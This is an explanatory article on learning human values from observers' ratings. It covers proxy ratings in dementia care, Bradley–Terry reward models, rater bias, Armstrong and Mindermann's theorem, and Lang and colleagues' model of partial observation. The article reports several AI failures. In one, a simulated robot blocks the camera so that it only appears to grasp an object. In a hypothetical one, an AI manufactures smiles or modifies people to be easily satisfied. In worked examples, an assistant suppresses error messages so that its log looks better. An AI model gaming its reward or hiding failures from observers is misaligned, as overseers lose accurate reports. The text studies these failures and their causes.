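# Learning human values from observers' ratings and reactions

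## What it means to learn one person's values from another's judgement

In value learning, an AI system tries to infer what people want or value from data about them, so that its designers don't have to specify those values by hand. Daniel Dewey suggested this approach in his 2011 paper "Learning What to Value". According to the wiki of LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI safety, he proposed giving an agent a pool of possible utility functions (rules that assign a number to each outcome), each with a probability. The agent would then act on the expected value across the pool, given its interactions so far.

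That proposal does not specify where the evidence comes from. In practice, much of it comes from observers, people who watch, rate or react to what happens. These observers are often not the people whose lives the outcome changes.

Doctors faced this problem long before AI researchers did. Torisson, Stavenow and colleagues (2016), in *Reliability, validity and clinical correlates of the Quality of Life*, studied 200 hospital patients in Malmö, Sweden, with an average age of 83. The patients rated 13 aspects of their lives, such as physical health, mood, friends and money, from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent), for a total between 13 and 52. Caregivers separately rated 139 of the patients on the same scale. The patients' average total was 33.3 and the caregivers' was 30.6, and the caregivers gave lower marks on every item except money. Patients and caregivers also agreed only weakly on individual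 cases. On an index where 1 means perfect agreement, the totals scored 0.31 and the physical health item scored 0.05.

Suppose a hospital uses only the caregivers' forms to train software that recommends care. The caregiver is the observer, the patient is the affected person, and the software is the system that learns. The software learns about the patient's life only from the caregiver's opinion of it.

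### Who holds which role

One person can hold two of these roles. A chatbot user who presses "thumbs up" under an answer is both the observer and an affected person. Even then, the rating may not reflect how the answer ultimately affects the user, because the user judges it on reading it, and consequences such as a bad investment or a missed diagnosis may take months to appear. The answer may also affect people who cannot rate it, such as an employee who receives a dismissal letter that a manager wrote with the chatbot's help.

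Paid raters are usually further removed from the people whose values a model is meant to learn. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, discusses whose preferences those models learned. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, who ranked the models' answers to customers' requests without seeing the setting in which anyone would read them. The contractors followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers, so the researchers' own preferences also entered the data. The requests came from OpenAI's customers, and a customer may want users to spend more time on a platform when the users themselves do not. Most of the people the models may affect, directly or indirectly, never rate anything.

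### What an observer can supply

The most familiar signal is a rating, a deliberate evaluation of an outcome. It can be a score for one item or a comparison between two. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) explains that researchers widely use comparisons because they assume people find them easier to give than absolute scores.

A reaction is an expression that the person didn't intend as an evaluation. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 141 papers on human feedback and put such signals in their own category, which includes facial expressions, gaze and the brain's electrical responses to errors. Their example is a person who grimaces while a household robot cleans something the wrong way. A button press translates directly into a number, but a grimace needs a statistical model to interpret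 it, and that model can misread the face or link the grimace to the wrong event.

Observers can also judge how someone else fares, and the wording of the question matters a good deal. Engel, Sokolova and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives*, reviewed 96 studies of people with dementia and separated two versions of the task. On the family form of the scale used in Malmö, relatives rate the patient's life as they themselves see it, while on DEMQOL, another common questionnaire, they give the answers they think the patient would give. Researchers call the second task substituted judgement, and across the review it brought observers' ratings closer to the patients' own. In *Gender-dependence of substituted judgment on quality of life in patients with dementia*, caregivers rated their own quality of life on one scale, then answered the same scale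 as they thought the patient would.

A judgement about how someone *should be treated* is further removed from that person's own values. A daughter may believe that her father is content in his flat and still want him in a care home, because she would worry less. Her recommendation is much better evidence of her own values than of his. Chatbot raters face the same ambiguity when they pick the "better" answer, because different answers may be better for the rater, the person who asked and society.

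### How a reward model turns comparisons into scores

AI developers mostly use human ratings to fit a reward model, a function that then scores new outcomes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard procedure for chatbots, they train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Any mistake in the reward model therefore becomes part of what the chatbot is trained to do.

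The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Give outcomes A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$. The chance that an observer prefers A is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the chance is $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, because only the difference matters, as Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method.

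Fitting uses the formula in reverse, to estimate the difference $d$ from the observers' choices. Suppose that 100 observers compare A with B and 73 of them choose A. The best-fitting $d$ makes this result most probable, which means it maximises $73 \log P + 27 \log(1-P)$, where $P$ is the logistic function of $d$. The maximum is at $P = 0.73$, so $d$ is the logarithm of 73/27, or about 1.

In practice, a reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number per answer, and developers adjust it over many different pairs. For each pair, the penalty is $-\log P$ of the choice the observer made. If the chosen answer scores 1 higher than the other, the penalty is about 0.31, and if it scores 1 lower, the penalty is about 1.31, so training pushes the scores towards the recorded choices. OpenAI's contractors mostly labelled each comparison only once, and they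 agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The network therefore pools opinions across similar pairs rather than through repeated votes on the same pair.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the formula as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process, and recommends judging a reward model by how well it predicts new comparisons and by the behaviour that training on it produces. *Open Rubric System* (2026) adds that one number per answer inevitably compresses many different kinds of preference. Single-score models remain the standard in RLHF, but some developers have moved to reward models that write a critique or apply a list of criteria before giving a verdict, a shift described in *CDRRM* (2026). Written criteria make a verdict easier to inspect, but leave open whose judgement they should reflect.

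### Value, bias and error

None of these formulas mentions the affected person. To bring that person in, write an observer's rating as a sum:

$$\text{rating} = \text{value to the affected person} + \text{bias} + \text{random error}$$

Random error covers slips, moods and misreadings that go one way as often as the other. Bias is systematic and takes two forms. Rater-specific bias differs between observers, as when one nurse marks harshly and another generously. Shared bias pushes all or most observers in the same direction.

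Suppose a patient's quality of life is truly 33 on the Malmö scale, and caregivers as a group rate it 3 points too low. Each caregiver also makes a random error with a typical size (standard deviation) of 6 points, so one caregiver's rating will be 30, give or take 6. If $n$ caregivers rate independently, the random error in their average shrinks to $6/\sqrt{n}$, which is 3 points for four caregivers and 0.6 for a hundred. Adding caregivers therefore tends to bring the average closer to 30, not to the true value of 33. Rater-specific bias also averages out if harsh and generous raters balance, but not if the same harsh nurse rates every patient.

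A reward model pools many comparisons, even when only about 40 people make them, as at OpenAI. Random error tends to average out, but a bias that the raters share does not. Shared bias also makes agreement among observers weaker evidence than it looks. Robertson, Cooper and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy rated quality of life of care home residents with dementia*, pooled studies in which staff and relatives rated care-home residents, and found no difference between the two groups' overall ratings. (Engel and colleagues cite other work in which staff gave the higher scores.) Two groups that agree may both be right or both be wrong by the same amount, and no one can determine which from their ratings alone.

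Comparisons remove one kind of shared bias. If observers mark every option 3 points too low, the 3 points cancel when they compare two options, so the bias doesn't affect a Bradley–Terry model. A bias that favours some options over others still distorts the results. Suppose answer B is worth 2 to the user and answer A is worth 1, but raters credit A with an extra 1.5 for its confident tone. They then value A at 2.5 and B at 2, and about 62% of them choose A, compared with 27% without the bias.

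*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the Bradley–Terry formula as a model of a noisy human labeller, so random error has a place in it. Shared bias has none. The fitted score simply absorbs it, and more data of the same kind only makes the estimate of value-plus-bias more precise. (Which parts of that sum unlimited data could ever separate is a matter for proofs.)

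### Why self-reports serve as the benchmark

Measuring an observer's bias requires a separate measure of the value to the affected person. The usual choice is self-report, what that person says about their own state or preference. This is partly a matter of definition. The World Health Organization defines quality of life as people's *perceptions* of their position in life, relative to their own goals and expectations, and nobody else has direct access to those perceptions. *Evaluating the quality of life of cancer patients* accordingly treats the patient as the most appropriate source. Engel and colleagues agree that a person's own perspective is ideal, and regard reports from relatives as a supplement that cannot replace it.

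Self-reports can also be wrong, but it is sometimes hard to tell whether they are. People with a chronic illness may adapt to it and come to rate a reduced life as a good one. Torisson and colleagues suggest that this "response shift" may explain the gap in Malmö, in which case the patients have adjusted to a lower level of function while their caregivers still measure them against the old one. If adaptation has made the patient's life better from the inside, the patient's higher score of 33.3 is correct and the caregivers are measuring a loss that the patient no longer feels. If the patient has only lowered the standard for what counts as "good", that score may be too high and the caregivers may have noticed something real. The scores are consistent with both explanations. The gap might also arise because patients with cognitive impairment lack insight into their condition, but Torisson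 and colleagues note that studies of milder dementia have failed to confirm that this affects the ratings.

People can also sincerely mispredict their own reactions when they say which treatment, job or chatbot would make them happiest. Others cannot answer reliably, or at all. People with mild to moderate dementia can rate their own quality of life, according to research that Engel and colleagues cite, but as the disease advances, the loss of memory, attention and language undermines their answers.

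A self-report is therefore one more rating, with its own bias and error. When a caregiver's score falls 2.7 points below a patient's, the difference is the caregiver's bias minus the patient's, plus noise. Researchers who treat the whole gap as the observer's mistake assume that the patient's bias is zero. The combined score on the Malmö scale is based on a milder assumption. It counts the patient's score twice and the caregiver's once, which gives an average of 32.4. That seems a sensible compromise, but the data don't determine the weights.

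### Why anyone relies on observers

Developers rely on observers partly because of cost. RLHF needs many comparisons, delivered on schedule, of outputs from the model being trained, and developers can hire firms that manage professional raters to supply them. This is still expensive, and Lambert puts even a *small* contract at about $500,000. But to follow up the people whom a chatbot's answers eventually affected, developers would have to find them and then wait for the effects. Observers also have a fairly easy task, since people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more readily than they can write a good one. Feedback from users costs less than professional ratings, though Metz and colleagues caution that people who volunteer a thumbs up or down tend to have felt strongly about the answer.

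Caregivers and clinicians are also easy to consult because they are already with the patient. Their impressions can shape treatment whether or not anyone records them, which is a reason to find out how accurate those impressions are.

The strongest reason to use observers is that some affected people cannot speak for themselves because of advanced dementia, severe distress or an inability to communicate. Without an observer, there is often no realistic way to get any evidence about them. But nobody can check the observer's judgement against their own reports. Every study in the review by Engel and colleagues had to include self-reports, and the patients' average score on a standard cognitive test indicated moderate impairment. Earlier research cited in the review found that patients and family caregivers disagreed more as dementia grew more severe. A correction based on patients who could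 still answer might therefore be too small, or wrong in some other way, for those who no longer can, and there would be no self-report to reveal the error.

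## What ratings and reactions can reveal in theory

Some reactions come from the affected people themselves, so a separate observer may seem unnecessary. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made an early proposal of this kind in his 2001 magazine column *Super-intelligent Machines*. Developers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then use the result as the source of reward for a much more intelligent machine, so that human happiness reinforced its behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it. The machine would also learn to predict people's future happiness, and those predictions would count as reward too.

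Hibbard preferred this to fixed laws for robots, because laws are ambiguous and someone has to interpret them. He also warned against reducing the reward to one number. If a machine maximised average happiness, the deaths of unhappy people might increase its reward. His model was instead a mother who values each of her children and gives her energy where it is needed.

### Rewarding the sign of happiness

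In a 2006 draft book chapter, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, used Hibbard's proposal as an example of failure. He asked whether the machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. His later essay *Magical Categories* gives two separate reasons to worry.

A set of labelled pictures can fit more than one concept, so it doesn't determine which one a machine learns. Yudkowsky retells a story, which he says may not be true, about a neural network that the US Army wanted to use to find camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained it on 100 photos, half with tanks and half without, and it then classified another 100 correctly. In the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. It had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones, because the researchers' photos of tanks were taken on cloudy days and their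 photos of empty forest on sunny ones. Similarly, a set of pictures of smiles and frowns fits both a concept of "smile" that includes a molecular smiley face and one that excludes it.

The other reason applies even if recognition is perfect. A weak machine can get people to smile only by pleasing them, so rewarding it for smiles appears to work. A machine with advanced technology could instead fix people's faces into permanent smiles and manufacture more smiling faces. Smiles are good evidence of happiness only while the machine can't produce them without making people happy.

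Hibbard (2006) replied to the draft in an email to several mailing lists. He wrote that he had never proposed using the army's kind of network, and that a superintelligent machine would recognise expressions better than people do. He also pointed to a 2004 paper in which he had changed the design. One set of learning processes would keep relearning what human happiness looks like, rewarded by people's agreement, while another set would learn how to behave, rewarded by the recognised happiness. In a second email, Hibbard explicitly withdrew the idea of hard-wired recognition. His public *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human one.

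Yudkowsky (2006) agreed that a superintelligent machine could tell human smiles from molecular smiley faces, but that doesn't settle which it will count as happiness. A neural network trained to spot tanks in photos can register both the tank and the clouds and still sort the photos by the clouds. He thought the 2004 design had the same problem, because a machine rewarded for human agreement could build tiny speakers that play sounds of approval. In another email, he argued that a young machine can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody ever corrects it for making them, and that once it can, the smiley faces vastly outnumber people's frowns.

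Hibbard answered that people broadly agree on how to classify things. A machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn that consensus, under which a smiley face is clearly not a human. This is a good answer for cases people have already judged. It is weaker for situations that arise only after the machine has become powerful, and it doesn't address a machine that recognises smiles perfectly and then manufactures them.

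Hibbard later found a fault in his design that was unrelated to recognition. By 2008 the design rewarded "long-term life satisfaction", and in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012) he conceded that a machine would maximise this reward by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. He still rejected the smiley-face claim, but considered it moot. His concession is arguably more damaging than that claim, because the modified people really would be satisfied, and reading their faces more accurately would not reveal that anything had gone wrong. Both men were arguing about machines far more capable than any that existed, so their exchange is not evidence of how often such failures occur in practice. Experiments with facial expressions have more bearing on that question.

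### Which biases change what a machine learns

A machine can also learn the wrong values when it has no influence over anyone. Suppose an elderly patient values a quiet day at home (A) at 6 and a day of organised activities (B) at 4. Relatives compare the two on the patient's behalf, and their scores are the patient's values $V$ plus a shared bias $b$. The Bradley–Terry model then recovers the difference

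$$r_A - r_B = (V_A - V_B) + (b_A - b_B)$$

| | Score for A | Score for B | Relatives who choose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 6 | 4 | 88% |
| Both underrated by 2 | 4 | 2 | 88% |
| A underrated by 3, B by 0 | 3 | 4 | 27% |

A bias that affects both options equally cancels, as before, but a quiet day may look bleak to a visitor. If the relatives underrate it by 3 and judge the activities correctly, the software learns the reverse of the patient's order, because the quiet day is better for the patient by only 2. The order reverses whenever the extra bias against the better option is larger than that option's advantage in value. The same relatives would still rank the quiet day above the activities if it were worth 8, so uneven bias is most likely to reverse the order when options are close in value.

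If raters are off by the same amount on everything, comparisons between their ratings are still correct, but the scores themselves are wrong. Suppose a hospital offers extra help to everyone who scores below 5. A patient whose true score is 6 will be included if their relatives underrate everything by 2. The software may also conclude that one patient is worse off than another when the only difference is that the first patient's relatives rate more harshly.

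A bias can also change a decision that involves risk without changing how observers rank the outcomes. Suppose a full recovery is worth 10 to a patient, the present condition 4 and a failed operation 0. An operation with an even chance of full recovery or failure is worth 5 on average, which is better than staying at 4. Observers who underrate full recovery by 4 but judge the other outcomes correctly still rank all three in the right order. But their scores make the operation worth only 3 on average, so software that learned from them would advise against it.

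### One behaviour, many explanations

Another explanation would produce the same data, in which 27% of relatives choose the quiet day. The relatives may be judging perfectly, and the patient may really prefer the organised day by 1 point. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved a general result of this kind about inferring what people want from what they do.

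Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by two components. The reward function $R$ represents what the person wants by giving a number to each action in each situation. The planner $p$ turns that reward function into behaviour, and contains all of the person's rationality, mistakes and biases. The result is a policy $\pi$, which specifies what the person does in every situation, so $p(R) = \pi$. They assume that the learning system is given the exact $\pi$, so more observation would add no information, and the only remaining task is to split $\pi$ into a planner and a reward function.

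Every reward function is compatible with the person's behaviour, because any $R$ can be paired with a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore places no limit on what the person might want. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this result with an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show how badly a system acting on the person's behalf could do. Whatever the system does, there is some reward function, compatible with everything it has observed, under which its shortfall from the best result is at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

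Other ambiguities in this kind of inference are milder. Adding a constant to a reward function, or multiplying it by a positive number, leaves the order of preferences unchanged. Some others disappear if the system can watch a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. Neither point helps when the person may be irrational in unknown ways.

When many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. They then construct three "degenerate" splits, which are absurd but reproduce the policy exactly. Applied to a man who eats a doughnut every afternoon and then complains about it, they are:

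- The reward is zero for everything, and the planner simply outputs $\pi$. The man wants nothing, and eats doughnuts because that is what he does.
- The reward is 1 for whatever he actually does and 0 for anything else, and the planner always picks the action with the highest immediate reward. He is perfectly rational and wants both the doughnut and the complaint.
- The reward is −1 for whatever he does and 0 for anything else, and the planner always picks the lowest. He dislikes everything he does, and unfailingly does it.

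Any correct split has to contain enough information to reproduce $\pi$, so it can't be much shorter than $\pi$. Each degenerate split is $\pi$ with a few lines of code added, so it is close to the minimum length. A sensible split seems to need much more code, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects the man in each situation, including, for example, why an irrelevant number shifts the price people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. A preference for short explanations therefore favours the degenerate splits.

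Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate splits are near the minimum, provided that the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They only conjecture the claim about sensible splits, and support it with qualitative arguments, such as the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. They also find that measures of simplicity that include running time don't solve the problem.

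Excluding the three absurd splits would not be enough, because a sensible split has a mirror image. Reverse the sign of every reward, and use a planner that reverses the signs back before it acts. If $-p$ is defined by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$, then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

The new pair describes a person who wants the exact opposite, and it takes only slightly more code to write down.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate such a reversal with a hand of poker. Alice holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has four tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. If Alice wants money, she calls because the odds favour her. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, she calls because his confidence convinces her that he has the tens. In this hand the two rewards are exact opposites, yet they lead to the same action. In practice, an observer could watch what Alice does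 when she knows Bob's cards, but interpreting that evidence requires many assumptions about how people work.

The theorem concerns a person's own behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann do not apply it to people who rate outcomes for others. Extending it to these raters is a short inference, because giving a rating is also a kind of behaviour. If the affected person's values are $V$, accurate observers report $V$. If the person's values are instead $-V$, inverted observers, who always report the opposite of what is good for that person, report $-(-V)$, which is also $V$. For example, if pain relief gets +3 and a fall gets −3, the ratings fit both accurate observers of a patient who likes relief and inverted observers of a patient who enjoys falling, and collecting more ratings cannot show which is correct.

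Less bizarre splits are just as easy to construct. For any proposed values $V'$, set the bias to the rating minus $V'$, and the sum will match the data exactly. Third-party ratings leave more room for this than a person's own choices do, since they also depend on what the observer believes about the person and wants for them. (Observers with a limited view of events add a further problem, which has its own theory.)

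The ratings alone can't rule out an explanation in which the patient enjoys falling. We rightly reject it because we already know that people dislike falling and that observers usually mean well.

### Assumptions that the data cannot supply

The *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* includes the argument that people are good at learning the values of those they are close to for long enough, so much more intelligent machines should be able to do it too. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people judge each other's values and often reach the same conclusions. But their theorem applies to human observers as well, so people must be relying on shared assumptions that they did not learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and they include beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A machine needs them too, whether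 its designers write them in or it copies them from people's judgements.

Copying people's assumptions requires choosing whose to copy. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study they cite, some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one of the answers.

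Armstrong's essay *Normative assumptions* discusses several candidate assumptions. The simplest is that stated regret is accurate. If a man eats a doughnut and then says he shouldn't have, this counts against the explanation that he wanted it all along. But regret can also follow bad luck or a precaution that proved unnecessary. A traveller who buys insurance and has an uneventful trip may say "I shouldn't have bought that", although the decision was sensible. Armstrong singles out regret about the decision itself, as when people say they knew at the time that it was wrong. This excludes the insurance case, but not the case of someone whose friends have talked her into feeling guilty about a good decision.

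A broader assumption is that whatever people say about their values is true. This fails when someone says "I am not racist" but is lying or mistaken. Developers could train a system to discount such statements, but someone would have to label the false ones, and those labels could be dishonest or mistaken too. If other people supply the labels, their biases would affect whose statements the system believes.

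Even logical consistency, which looks more objective, can be judged only by someone who already knows which differences between situations matter. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, but a person who prefers cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch isn't being inconsistent. A standard demonstration of irrationality is the *money pump*, a series of trades that a person accepts one by one, ending up with the same goods and less money. A reader of Armstrong's essay commented that such a person might enjoy making the choices, and so would have got something for the money.

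Armstrong's discussion of emotion starts from experiments on *anchoring*, in which people hear an irrelevant number and then offer a price close to it. Almost everyone regards this as a bias. Armstrong then imagines that the seller compliments or insults the buyers instead, and that this changes their offers in the same way. In a third version, the exchange is also broadcast to the world. He would call the third response perfectly rational and place the second somewhere between bias and rationality. The behaviour is the same each time, but people think public humiliation is relevant to their values and a random number is not.

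Strong emotions may be signs of real preferences, but not as a general rule. A child's terror of a vaccination is real, yet missing the injection could still be worse for the child. Visible emotion can also make things look better than they are, as when a patient smiles to reassure a nurse.

The last candidate is people's stories about themselves. According to Armstrong, people see themselves as having a few complex emotions and preferences, and dismiss small isolated ones as quirks they could lose without becoming someone else. Observers who rely on these stories may overlook things that matter. For example, care-home staff may see a resident's attachment to a particular chair as a quirk when the chair matters more to her than anything else there.

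Armstrong suggests first choosing the main emotions and narratives, then training an AI to recognise them, and only then letting it interpret people's answers. The recognition step is close to Hibbard's 2001 proposal, but here the recognised emotions help to interpret other evidence instead of serving as the reward. Armstrong admits that this is rather vague, and that different people and cultures would resolve the inconsistencies differently. Combining the assumptions would help with some of the failures; for instance, the child's later account could outweigh the fear. But the system would need a rule for deciding which evidence takes priority, which is itself a normative assumption.

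### Modelling specific mistakes

The theorem allows for every conceivable planner. Researchers can infer much more if they assume that people make a few known kinds of mistake, as Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) did in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*.

Their model covers false beliefs and *hyperbolic discounting*, the tendency to overweight immediate rewards. The value of a reward delayed by $d$ is multiplied by $1/(1+kd)$, where $k$ sets the strength of the effect. With $k = 1$ and delays in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 now, so a person offered $100 today or $110 tomorrow takes the $100. If the choice is between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31, the discounted values are $3.23 and $3.44, so the person plans to wait for the $110. But on day 30 the $100 is available immediately, and the person takes it.

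Evans and colleagues applied the model to imaginary people looking for lunch in a small town drawn on a grid. Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, but stops to eat at a doughnut shop on the way. If she had wanted doughnuts from the start, she would probably have gone to a closer branch. The model can represent Alice as "naive", meaning she didn't foresee the temptation. Beth, a "sophisticated" planner, takes a longer route to the café to avoid the doughnuts.

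Given a route, the program gives more weight to combinations of preferences, beliefs, discount rates and randomness that make the route more likely. It infers from Alice's route that she either acts very randomly or is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnut shop, but not by much, or she would have resisted.

Allowing for time inconsistency can sharply change which preferences a model infers. In one example, a person goes out for lunch three times, twice to the doughnut shop and once to the café. A model without time inconsistency infers that the person prefers doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' model gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the café, because it can explain the two doughnut shop visits as lapses and the detour on the café day as an effort to avoid a lapse.

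They then asked people to interpret the same behaviour. In the first experiment, 120 participants were told that the person in the story had accurate information and had previously chosen the café. These participants gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In the second, 71 participants weren't told this and wrote their own explanations. Their explanations mentioned preferences and false beliefs more often than temptation, for example that Alice didn't know about the closer shop. For both routes, the model's three leading explanations matched those of the participants.

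The third experiment used the three lunches, and 54% of its 50 participants thought the person preferred the café. An even split is within the reported margin of 7 points, so this is weak evidence of a majority. But it suggests that many participants weren't simply counting visits.

These experiments show that the model reproduces people's judgements, but not that the judgements are correct, because the characters are fictional and have no actual preferences to check the judgements against. Evans and colleagues acknowledge the problem and make finding a better standard a priority for future work. The limitation is serious when the accuracy of human observers is itself in doubt.

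Their success is also compatible with the theorem, because the model excludes the troublesome explanations in advance. Its characters choose each option with a probability proportional to $e^{\alpha \times \text{expected utility}}$, where $\alpha$ runs from 0 (random choice) to infinity (perfect choice). If $\alpha$ could be negative, reversing the signs of both $\alpha$ and every utility would give exactly the same probabilities. By leaving out negative values, Evans and colleagues assume that people tend to choose what they themselves consider better. This is very reasonable, and Armstrong and Mindermann don't object to such assumptions. They hope that a few minimal ones, with enough data, will make it possible to infer the rest.

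A model can misread people's values if it leaves out one of their mistakes or motives. Someone may go to the doughnut shop out of loyalty to a friend who works there, and Evans and colleagues' model would have to attribute this to taste, temptation, false belief or chance. Software that learns from relatives' ratings has the same weakness. If its model includes a bias against quiet days and gets the size of that bias right, the software can add back the 3 points and recover the patient's 6 and 4. If the model allows only for some relatives being harsher than others, the software will infer that the patient prefers organised activities. Both models can fit the relatives' ratings equally well, so the size of the correction has to be learned from other data, such as self-reports from patients who can still give them.

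## Theory of observers who see only part of what happened

Observers can also go wrong because, unlike the relatives who underrate a quiet day, they don't know what happened. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained AI systems on people's choices between pairs of short clips of behaviour. According to OpenAI's post about the work, *Learning from human preferences*, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to grasp objects instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The raters mistook this for a grasp, and their approval reinforced the behaviour.

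The raters' values were sound. They wanted the robot to grasp the object, and they rewarded what they thought was a grasp. OpenAI solved this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues, but it could do so only because someone had noticed the trick and knew what the raters were missing.

### From events to a choice

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, built a mathematical model of this situation. Their running example is an AI assistant that installs software on a user's computer, while an observer sees only the log file. The model has four steps:

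1. A sequence of states $s$ occurs. For example, the assistant installs one package, fails to install another and stops. The sequence has a true value $G(s)$, the sum of the rewards for its states.
2. The observer receives an observation $o$, here the log, which may leave things out.
3. The observer forms a belief $B(s \mid o)$, which gives a probability to each sequence that might lie behind the log.
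4. The observer values the log at the average of $G$ under that belief. When the observer compares two logs, these averages are the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula.

The average in the last step, which we can call the apparent value, is

$$\hat{G}(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

If the observer sees everything, unlimited comparisons reveal the true value of every sequence up to a constant, which is enough to determine the best behaviour. Ordinary RLHF assumes that the observer does see everything. If the observer sees only the log, but the software treats each choice as a judgement of what really happened, the software learns the apparent value instead. Lang and colleagues prove this for cases where the same state always looks the same. Training then favours whatever looks best to the observer. If all the observers read the log in the same way, the error is a bias they share.

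In this model, $G$ stands for the observer's own values. When a relative judges a patient's life, $G$ is what the relative considers good for the patient. The relative's mistakes about what happened therefore add to any mistakes about what the patient values.

### Deceptive inflation

Lang and colleagues define two kinds of error. The *overestimation error* is the amount by which a sequence's apparent value exceeds its true value, and the *underestimation error* is the amount by which the apparent value falls short. By their definition, the behaviour that RLHF favours shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher average overestimation error than the truly best behaviour and also looks better to the observer.

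In the first example, the assistant has installed a graphics driver, which is worth 1, and can try to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. The total becomes 11 if the installation succeeds and −4 if it fails. The assistant can also add a command that suppresses error messages. The observer dislikes hidden failures, so a suppressed failure is worth −5. Let the chance of success be 50%.

If a log mentions only the driver, the assistant could have stopped there (a value of 1) or hidden a failure (a value of −5). If the observer thinks these are equally likely, the log's apparent value is their average, −2.

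| After installing the driver, the assistant | True average value | Apparent average value |
|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 |
| tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

Logging errors is best, but hiding them looks better to the observer. Half the time, the installation succeeds and the observer sees a success worth 11. The other half of the time, the observer sees a log that makes the outcome appear to be worth −2 when it is actually worth −5. The observer therefore overestimates the value by 3 in half of all cases, or by 1.5 on average.

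A little suspicion isn't enough to prevent this. If the observer gives probability $h$ to a hidden failure, the short log has an expected value of $1 - 6h$, while an openly logged failure is worth −4. The observer therefore rates hiding errors above logging them until $h$ exceeds 5/6, or about 83%.

The assistant can deceive without intending to. Lang and colleagues use a definition from earlier work, under which a system deceives if it systematically causes false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth.

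### Overjustification

Strong suspicion causes a different problem. Suppose that installing CUDA has only a 10% chance of success and that the observer is 90% sure that a short log hides a failure. The best choice is now to stop after installing the driver, which is worth 1, but this produces the short log, which the observer values at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA without hiding errors is worth −2.5 on average, and the observer values it correctly. RLHF therefore favours attempting an installation that will probably fail, because the visible failure shows that the assistant isn't hiding anything.

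Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*. The favoured behaviour has a lower average underestimation error than the best behaviour, but also a lower true value. They compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work in detail. The adviser is better informed, but there is no time left to discuss what to do next.

In the second example, ordinary RLHF doesn't find the best behaviour at any level of trust. The assistant has installed the programming language Python and can add NumPy, a package for numerical work. Installing NumPy succeeds half the time. Success adds 5 to the reward, and failure subtracts 1. By default the log records only errors, so a successful installation doesn't appear in it. A "verbose" setting records successes too, but the observer finds the long log annoying, which subtracts 1.

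| The assistant | True average value | Looks to an observer who thinks silence means success 10% of the time | Looks to an observer who thinks so 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| installs NumPy with the default log | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| installs NumPy with the verbose log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| skips NumPy | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The assistant learns to overjustify by producing the verbose log if the observer is distrustful, and to skip installing NumPy but still get credit for it if the observer is trusting. The default installation doesn't look best at any level of trust, because it looks the same as skipping NumPy when it succeeds and worse when it fails.

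Lang and colleagues prove that if a given state always looks the same to the observer, and the behaviour RLHF favours differs from the truly best behaviour, then the favoured behaviour must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The result also holds for direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. It doesn't establish how large the loss will be, or how often it will occur in real products. But observers of real products do have a limited view. Lang and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's users rate answers without seeing the web pages the system has read. Users who rate an answer before they know its consequences are in a similar position.

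### When the observer's beliefs are known

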